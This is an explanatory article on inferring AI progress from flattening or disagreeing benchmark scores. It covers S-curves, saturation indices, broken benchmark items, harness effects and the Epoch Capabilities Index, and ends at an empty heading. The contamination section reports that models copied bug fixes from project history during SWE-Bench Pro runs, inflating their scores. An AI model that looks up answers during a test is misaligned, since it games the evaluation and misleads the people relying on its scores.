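# Forecasting AI progress when benchmark scores flatten or disagree

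## What a benchmark score measures and how forecasts are drawn from it

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, usually from what earlier systems could do. Most of the evidence is test scores. Developers and independent organisations run each new model on standard tests, plot the results against release dates and extend the curve. A curve can flatten either because AI has stopped improving or because the test has run out of hard questions. Two tests can also show quite different rates of progress for the same models over the same months. Forecasters therefore need to know what they can infer about the next year or two from a flat curve, or from two curves that disagree.

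A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks, or items, may be exam questions, bugs in real software or visual puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the score as the average of the model's chances of success on each item. The frontier score is the best score any model has reached by a given date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) plots it as a running maximum, which never falls, so an inflated result stays in the curve until a model scores higher. A plateau is a period when the frontier score barely rises, whatever the cause.

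Trend extrapolation assumes that a pattern in past data will continue. The simplest version fits a curve to release dates and frontier scores and reads off its value at a future date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares this with a two-step method, which first fits a straight line from release date to a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One such measure is the Elo rating (a chess-style ranking number) from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Some whole reports are based on extrapolation, such as *AI in 2030*, subtitled "Extrapolating current trends", from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call their own forecast of this kind naive because it leaves out whatever drives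 the trend. Progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research.

### Score, ability and usefulness

A benchmark score records how well one model did on one set of tasks. It is meant to be evidence of ability, which is how well the model does that kind of task in general, including tasks that aren't in the test. Usefulness is what people get out of the model in their work. Writers on AI often confuse the three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, so that a good score on maths problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) instead presents its scores as observed performance, which may differ from underlying competence.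 Psychologists call this issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

Inferring usefulness from ability can also lead to errors. By 2018 language models had passed the human score on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Forecasters can also underestimate real-world effects. Respondents to a forecasting survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

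The value of a given score depends on the job. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. The autopilot may be equally useless at every success rate below the last fraction of a percent before 100%. The scientific system could transform a field at any success rate above zero, and raising the rate further would add comparatively little.

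To judge the speed of progress, one also needs to know whether a score is on an ordinal or an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more of what is measured, but the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps in the number represent equal differences in what is measured.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, which give only an order, from interval scales, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. His table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as an example of ordinal measurement. A model that scores 60% gets one and a half times as many answers right as one that scores 40%, but this does not show that it is one and a half times as good at maths. Similarly, rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 80% add the same number of right answers,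 but the gains in ability may differ. Claims that progress is "speeding up" or "slowing down" compare the sizes of gains, so they need an interval scale of ability, whereas a benchmark on its own gives only the order.

### Why steady progress traces an S

Converting scores to something like an interval scale requires a model of how ability produces answers. The usual one comes from item response theory, a statistical method older than AI testing that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, on one scale. An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. Sun and colleagues point out that counting how many AI models fail an item is a poor substitute, because it matters which models failed. An item that three of the strongest systems fail may be harder than one that ten weak systems fail.

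The simplest version, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) identifies as the Rasch model, uses nothing but the gap between ability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. When ability equals difficulty, the power is zero, so the exp term is 1 and the score is 50%. The score is near 0% when ability is far below difficulty, because the exp term is very large, and near 100% when ability is far above difficulty, because the term is close to zero.

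In a hypothetical example, a benchmark's items are all equally hard, and the ability of frontier models starts 3 units below that difficulty and rises by 1.5 units every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5% | – | 1 to 20 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18% | 13 | 1 to 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 32 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 82% | 32 | 4.5 to 1 |
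| 4 | +3.0 | 95% | 13 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | +4.5 | 98.9% | 3.6 | 90 to 1 |
| 6 | +6.0 | 99.8% | 0.9 | 403 to 1 |

The underlying progress is steady throughout the table, with the odds multiplying by about 4.5 every year. The scores nevertheless appear to start slowly, take off and then plateau.

Equal gains in ability raise a score less near the top of the scale because the curve relating score to ability flattens there. Differentiating the curve's formula shows that the score rises at a rate of score × (1 − score) per unit of ability. At 50% that is 0.25, or 25 points per unit; at 95% it is under 5. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same expression for models' scores over working time and also concludes that equal underlying growth produces smaller gains near saturation, the state in which a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito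 and Zhang (2026) build a related idea into an economic model of testing: an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of frontier models. They assume this rather than measure it, but for a single item it follows from the slope of the curve, which is steepest where ability matches difficulty.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. Ho and colleagues allow for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, and a wider spread of difficulty produces a gentler, longer S-curve. Item difficulties can also cluster, which can make scores nearly flatten far below the ceiling. Suppose half the items sit 3 units below the middle of the scale and half sit 3 units above it. If the capability of the best models rises from 1 unit below the middle to 1 unit above it, their score rises only from 45% to 55%. If all the items were in the middle, the score would rise from 27% to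 73%.

Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items, the benchmark can, in the worst case, miss the improvement however many times the test is rerun.

### Two ways to misread the curve

A straight line through the scores for years 1 to 3 (18%, 50% and 82%) puts year 4 at 114%. Nobody publishes that forecast, but a straight-line forecast of 93% looks reasonable and rests on the same mistake. At the bottom of the curve, a straight line gives a forecast that is too low. Scores of 5% and then 18% suggest about 32% for the next year, when the formula gives 50%.

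Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real reported bugs in Python projects, were too high in 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The median forecast for the end of the year in the 2025 forecasting survey was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the same respondents guessed too low on two tests with lower starting scores. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, went from 35% to 82% when they expected 62%, and OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, went from 24.5% to 72.6% when they expected 60%. These errors are consistent with extending past scores in a straight line, which would give forecasts that are too high near the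 top of the scale and too low near the bottom.

The S-curve explains little of this, though. After correcting for the curve's bend by putting the scores back through the formula, Cybench and OSWorld each gained about 2.1 units of ability relative to difficulty, while SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%, gained about 1.2, less than 60% as much. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used an S-curve and still forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. Fitting the right shape rules out absurd forecasts, but it doesn't show whether scores on a particular test will keep pace with the rest. Faults in the test may also have contributed, since errors in a benchmark can cap the reachable score below 100%.

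The opposite mistake is to read a flattening curve as a halt in progress. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack essay, finds that the levelling curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is evidence of slowing improvement if taken at face value. The essay then rightly raises the ceiling effect and moves on to another benchmark.

In the table, ability grows as fast in year 6 as in year 2, but the year 6 gain adds fewer than two correct answers on a 200-item test. If frontier ability had stopped growing in year 5, the scores would look almost the same. Ho and colleagues note that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%.

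Flat scores at the top of a benchmark are therefore weak evidence either that progress has stopped or that it has continued. Anyone who claims that it continued needs other evidence, some of which may survive in the transcripts of the test runs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how models solved items that nearly all of them now get right, and found that the transcripts still held information about capability that the scores no longer provided.

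Forecasters need to infer ability from scores, but the derivation runs from ability to score. Yearly scores of 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% imply steady progress only if the formula is right. With a different curve linking ability to score, the same scores could come from ability that surged and then stalled. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises this objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well, and if each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

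The data seldom show which curve shape is right. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compared fits to the frontier scores on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, a straight line fit better than both kinds of S-curve, with about ten data points per benchmark. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), which others read as growing exponentially. According to a footnote, the dataset was so small that the curve had to be fitted in-sample, and the fit is meant to locate the bend in the curve rather than to give accurate forecasts.

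The choice of scale also depends on what someone wants the model for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes users for whom near-perfect accuracy on a fixed test is enough from users who care about each further tenfold cut in the error rate. For example, a job might consist of 100 tasks like those in the table, with independent failures, any one of which ruins the whole job. In year 4, at 95% per task, the model finishes the job less than 1% of the time. In year 5 it finishes about 33% of the time, and in year 6 about 78%. Over those two years the benchmark curve is nearly flat and the success rate on the long job rises steeply, though both reflect the same gain of 1.5 units a year.

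## Flat scores caused by the test itself

A benchmark's scores can stop rising while models keep improving. The items may all have become easy, or they may still be far too hard. The scoring may mark correct answers wrong on some items, or the software around the model may limit its performance. These causes produce different evidence, so a forecaster can often identify the cause before drawing conclusions about AI. Contamination, in which a model has seen the test's questions or answers in training, instead raises scores without raising ability.

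### What saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences and the top score is near the highest the test allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and later models may still pull ahead.

A test is saturated when it can no longer rank the best models at a given date. Saturation is only one possible cause of a plateau, which is a flattening of the frontier score over time.

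A model can also reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates that human teams in a competition would score about 30% on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, or 52% when the teams' successes are pooled. Its author doubts the adjustment behind both figures, but a model that matched either one would still fail to solve about half the problems or more.

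Saturation also doesn't prove that AI has solved the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that scores near the ceiling of a well-designed test can show mastery. But models with the same score on a faulty or narrow test may differ substantially in ability.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the crowding of top scores into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both as fractions, on a test of n items. They then estimate how far chance could move each score (its standard error), divide the gap between the two scores by the combined error, and convert the result to an index:

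SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

index = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The paper classes saturation as high when the index is 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and as very high when it is 0.9 or more.

This formula for the standard error divides by √n instead of the usual n, so that test size doesn't dominate the result. This can change the index a lot. If the best model scores 80% on 500 items and the fifth-best scores 74%, the index is 0.80, or "high". With n in place of √n, it would be 0.006, or "very low". An ordinary significance test would also find a significant difference between the two models.

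The formula also leaves out the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, so the top model always counts as having reached it. On a 100-item test where the best model scores 2% and the fifth-best scores 0%, the index is 0.82, although the models fail almost every item. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index at low scores reflects the limits of current models rather than a completed task. Anyone who uses the index therefore has to look at the score as well.

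To apply the index, they went through 61 reports from major developers, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept the text benchmarks that had enough use and enough published results, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60, and 0.9 or higher for 14 of those 29.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index even when every score is the same.

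Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

- Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Citation counts did not predict saturation once the authors allowed for age.
- Benchmarks with private questions saturated about as much as public ones.

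The paper's finding that keeping questions private doesn't help is weak because it rests on too few private benchmarks. The first version, from February 2026, classified 8 of the 60 benchmarks as private, and the June version classifies only 4 that way. The February version also rejected the idea that English-only tests saturate faster, while the June version only reports finding no support for it. Expert-written benchmarks did hold up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

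### No headroom

The simplest reason for a flat curve is that models have already solved almost every item. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed the top three scores on that bug-fixing test as 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The test has 500 tasks, so the gap between first and third is four tasks. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

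This case is easy to detect because the top scores cluster near 100%. Other causes can flatten a curve well below that.

### Items that reject right answers

Suppose correct answers are always marked wrong on 10% of a benchmark's items, because the answer key is mistaken or the automatic check is too strict. A perfect model then scores 90%, and a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 45%. The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical, in which the ability of the best models rises by 1.5 units every year.

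| Year | Score if all items were sound | Recorded score | Yearly gain in ability that the recorded scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | – |
| 3 | 82% | 74% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 89.0% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 0.1 |

The last column shows the result of putting the recorded scores back through the S-curve formula, which assumes that 100% is reachable. The implied gain shrinks almost to nothing, even though the true gain is 1.5 units every year. On a chart, the curve climbs and then flattens just under 90%. This looks more like a real slowdown than a curve that flattens at 99% does, because there still seem to be ten points left to gain.

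One sign that the test itself is capping scores is that each new leading model fails the same items as the last. Very hard items produce the same pattern, so someone has to read the items to find out which is the cause.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. By June, the figure had risen to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the errors in all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

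*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4. A forecaster using a faulty benchmark can therefore get the order of models roughly right but the level and date of a plateau wrong.

After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the test were responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI audited the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`,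 which the task description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which implies a maximum score near 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. If the cap was real, the best models were already close to it at 80.9%, and the slowdown was poor evidence about their ability.

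OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Software engineers judged 249 of these broken, while a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

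The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so the benchmark does not have a cap of 70%. The share of faulty items gives a cap only if the faults make correct work fail. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. According to Morph, a software vendor, the data company Scale AI released a second version of the benchmark with 642 validated tasks in September 2026.

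### Contamination

The later scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to reconcile with a cap of 84%. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, a model that scored 97% failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have passed some of these by guessing the function name that the tests expect. Alternatively, the models may have seen the answers.

OpenAI has evidence that this happens. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

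OpenAI then ran a broader check. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get three other models to reveal them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's needed only a task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. The check shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

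A model can also find the answer during the test. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects, whose later history contains the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, dropped the benchmark after it found models copying fixes from that history. This effect is easier to measure, because a tester can block access to the source and run the same model again. Hyrax (2026) reports that when the coding-tool company Cursor did this, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also found that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. If that share holds for the whole test, the model looked up the answers to about 55% of the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up, so it could probably have solved most of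 those tasks unaided.

Epoch AI prevents this kind of lookup by deleting later project history and blocking network access. Comparing scores on old items with scores on new items of equal difficulty checks for exposure in training. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are the most exposed because hard items from specialists circulate less widely.

Contamination can also cause a plateau later, because an inflated record remains the frontier score until another model beats it. If the record is ten points too high, real ability may rise by the equivalent of ten points without changing the frontier score.

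### Stuck at the floor

A benchmark can also be too hard to show progress. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 70% per step it solves 2.8%, at 80% about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. On a test of 50 problems, the improvement from 50% to 70% per step adds one or two right answers, which is easy to mistake for luck. The next two improvements are only 10 points each, but they add about 4 and 12 right answers.

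In slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later ended. Models' scores clustered below the ceiling until there was a breakthrough in how developers built the models. The flat stretch was not a limit of AI, but forecasters could tell little from the scores about when it would end.

When scores are near zero, testers can detect progress by adding easier items of the same kind, giving credit for completed steps, or reading the transcripts to see how far each attempt got. If models are getting further into the problems, their ability is rising even though the score stays flat.

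### Harness and elicitation

A score measures a model together with its harness, the software around it in the test, which sets the model's tools, memory, number of attempts and budget. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance. If the harness or elicitation is inadequate, scores may level off even though the model could do better.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports the model's results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own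 models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score is 62.7% in the first column (Standard) and 99.9% in the second (Provider Adapter). Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A chart of Standard results alone would show plenty of room for improvement on a test that the same model could nearly complete.

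ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can overstate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, but it is about 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

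A change of harness can also create false progress in a trend line. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results because the upgrade would otherwise look like an improvement in AI. Developers' announcements can contain the same ambiguity. A comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's run of o3-mini gave 11%.

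To test whether the harness is limiting a score, forecasters can keep the model fixed and change the harness, for example by giving it a larger budget or better memory. If the score changes a lot, the plateau is weak evidence about the model's ability. Counting the runs that end because of a limit also helps. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI forces a model to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so a model that needs more would lose points. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI has seen models reach the token limits only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

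### What transcripts still show

Even on a saturated benchmark, a strong model may solve an item differently from a weaker one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether such differences reveal ability by recreating saturation with past models. The researchers used seven or eight models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of eight models from the next. They did this for late 2025 and early 2026, in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity.

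The researchers treated an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to these items, so they could not rely on scores. The researchers used item response theory to estimate each new model's true ability from the harder items.

The best method had an AI judge compare two transcripts at a time. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. Other methods used the length and style of the text, a numerical summary of the text, or a judge's score for one transcript at a time. Their errors were between 0.86 and 1.01, and none did significantly better than the baseline overall.

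The fivefold reduction in error is relative to a weak baseline. The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the reference models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A simple trend line might beat it too. The judge's advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the judge, errors rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models usually withhold that reasoning, which makes the method harder to apply to the most advanced systems. The method still beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, though they tested these only on coding.

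The method failed badly on a new type of model. The first reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in early 2025. Judges that had only late-2024 models for reference underestimated the maths ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge cut the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts did not account for all of it. A forecaster who relied on this method at the time would have missed most of the jump in maths.

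## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To follow progress for longer, forecasters have to combine easier and harder tests into one scale. Ho and colleagues developed a method for this, which Epoch AI uses to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's finding that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 comes from this index, so it matters how much of that result depends on the data and how much on the method.

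### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

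| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the combined scale. At that pace, they would take two and a half years to move through the middle range of scores on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

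In most uses of item response theory, an item is a single question. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item and use its average score, because question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any data.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and a model's successor improves on it by 2 units:

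| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 3) | 95% | 27% |
| Model B (ability 5) | 99% | 73% |
| Gain | 4 points | 46 points |

Progress between the same two models seems to have nearly stopped on the easy test but looks like a large jump on the hard one.

In practice, the method has to estimate both abilities and difficulties from the scores. The natural logarithm of the odds of success equals α(C − D), where C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. With α set to 1, model A's log-odds of 3 on the easy test and −1 on the hard one mean that the hard test is 4 units harder. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, an old model that took only the easy test and scored 50% has an ability of 0, and a new model that took only the hard test and scored 88% has an ability of 6. These two models have no test in common, but they can be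 compared because A and B took both tests.

If no model had taken both the hard test and another test, adding the same number to the hard test's difficulty and to the ability of every model that took it would leave the predicted scores unchanged. With only one such model, the hard test's slope would be unknown too. If A and B had scored 12% and 88% on the hard test, its difficulty would still be 4 but its slope would be 2.

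Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Their algorithm adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

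The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI sets the same two models at 130 and 150 on the ECI. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

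### How uncertain each score is

Scores near the ceiling give imprecise estimates of ability. If model B scored one point lower on the easy test by chance, the ability estimated from that test alone would fall from 5 to 4.1. A one-point drop on the hard test would lower that test's estimate only to 4.95. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

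The paper's error bars show how far a model's estimated capability can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse, so they measure sensitivity, not probability. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian estimation, which starts with wide ranges of possible values and narrows them to those that agree with the scores. This method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the remaining values and a range containing the middle 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because Epoch AI fixes their values, so every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

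The ranges can be wide. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a range from 140.5 to 157.8. The top of that range is higher than the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which set a record three months after Qwen3-Max was released.

### How fast the best models have improved

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI scale. A model with that capability would score about 85% on a test with a slope of 1 where GPT-5 scores 50%. Ho and colleagues also convert the forecast into a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

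The 0.55 figure averages a slower and a faster period. When Ho and colleagues let the trend line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Three years at the later rate would lead to about 4.7. They also tested a straight line drawn in September 2024, and its predictions for the following year were slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models appeared that month.

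Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021 and found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. It advises caution about estimates from before 2023. In a September 2026 update, it divided the record-setting models by type instead of date and found rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The periods covered by these two rates partly overlap, so their ratio is not a new estimate of the April 2024 change.

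| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The slower rate depends heavily on the score of GPT-4, the first model in that series. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the last model, rises by 5.8 points a year. The rise would be 8.6 points a year if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its range, and 3.9 if it were at the top. Progress after the first reasoning models is therefore faster by a factor of 1.6 to 3.6.

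No model set a record between 9 June and 1 September 2026. By late August the trend line had reached 165, two and a half points above Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that time ran from about 162 to 170, and the first two gaps between records in the reasoning-model series each lasted more than three months.

Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's scores, puts the frontier at 174, but it puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. GPT-4 hasn't changed, so the difference presumably comes from new data or a new method. Anyone who adds 174 to the end of the table may count part of that revision as progress.

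### How soon an acceleration would be visible

Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a future speed-up by simulating benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. They refitted the scale as the scores came in, allowed the trend line to change slope once, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up.

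Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose real doublings happen in one period out of ten and the method catches every one. In 100 periods it would raise 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm, together with other evidence, as a reason to investigate. In the historical data, the April 2024 change was a factor of 1.95, just below their twofold threshold.

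### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

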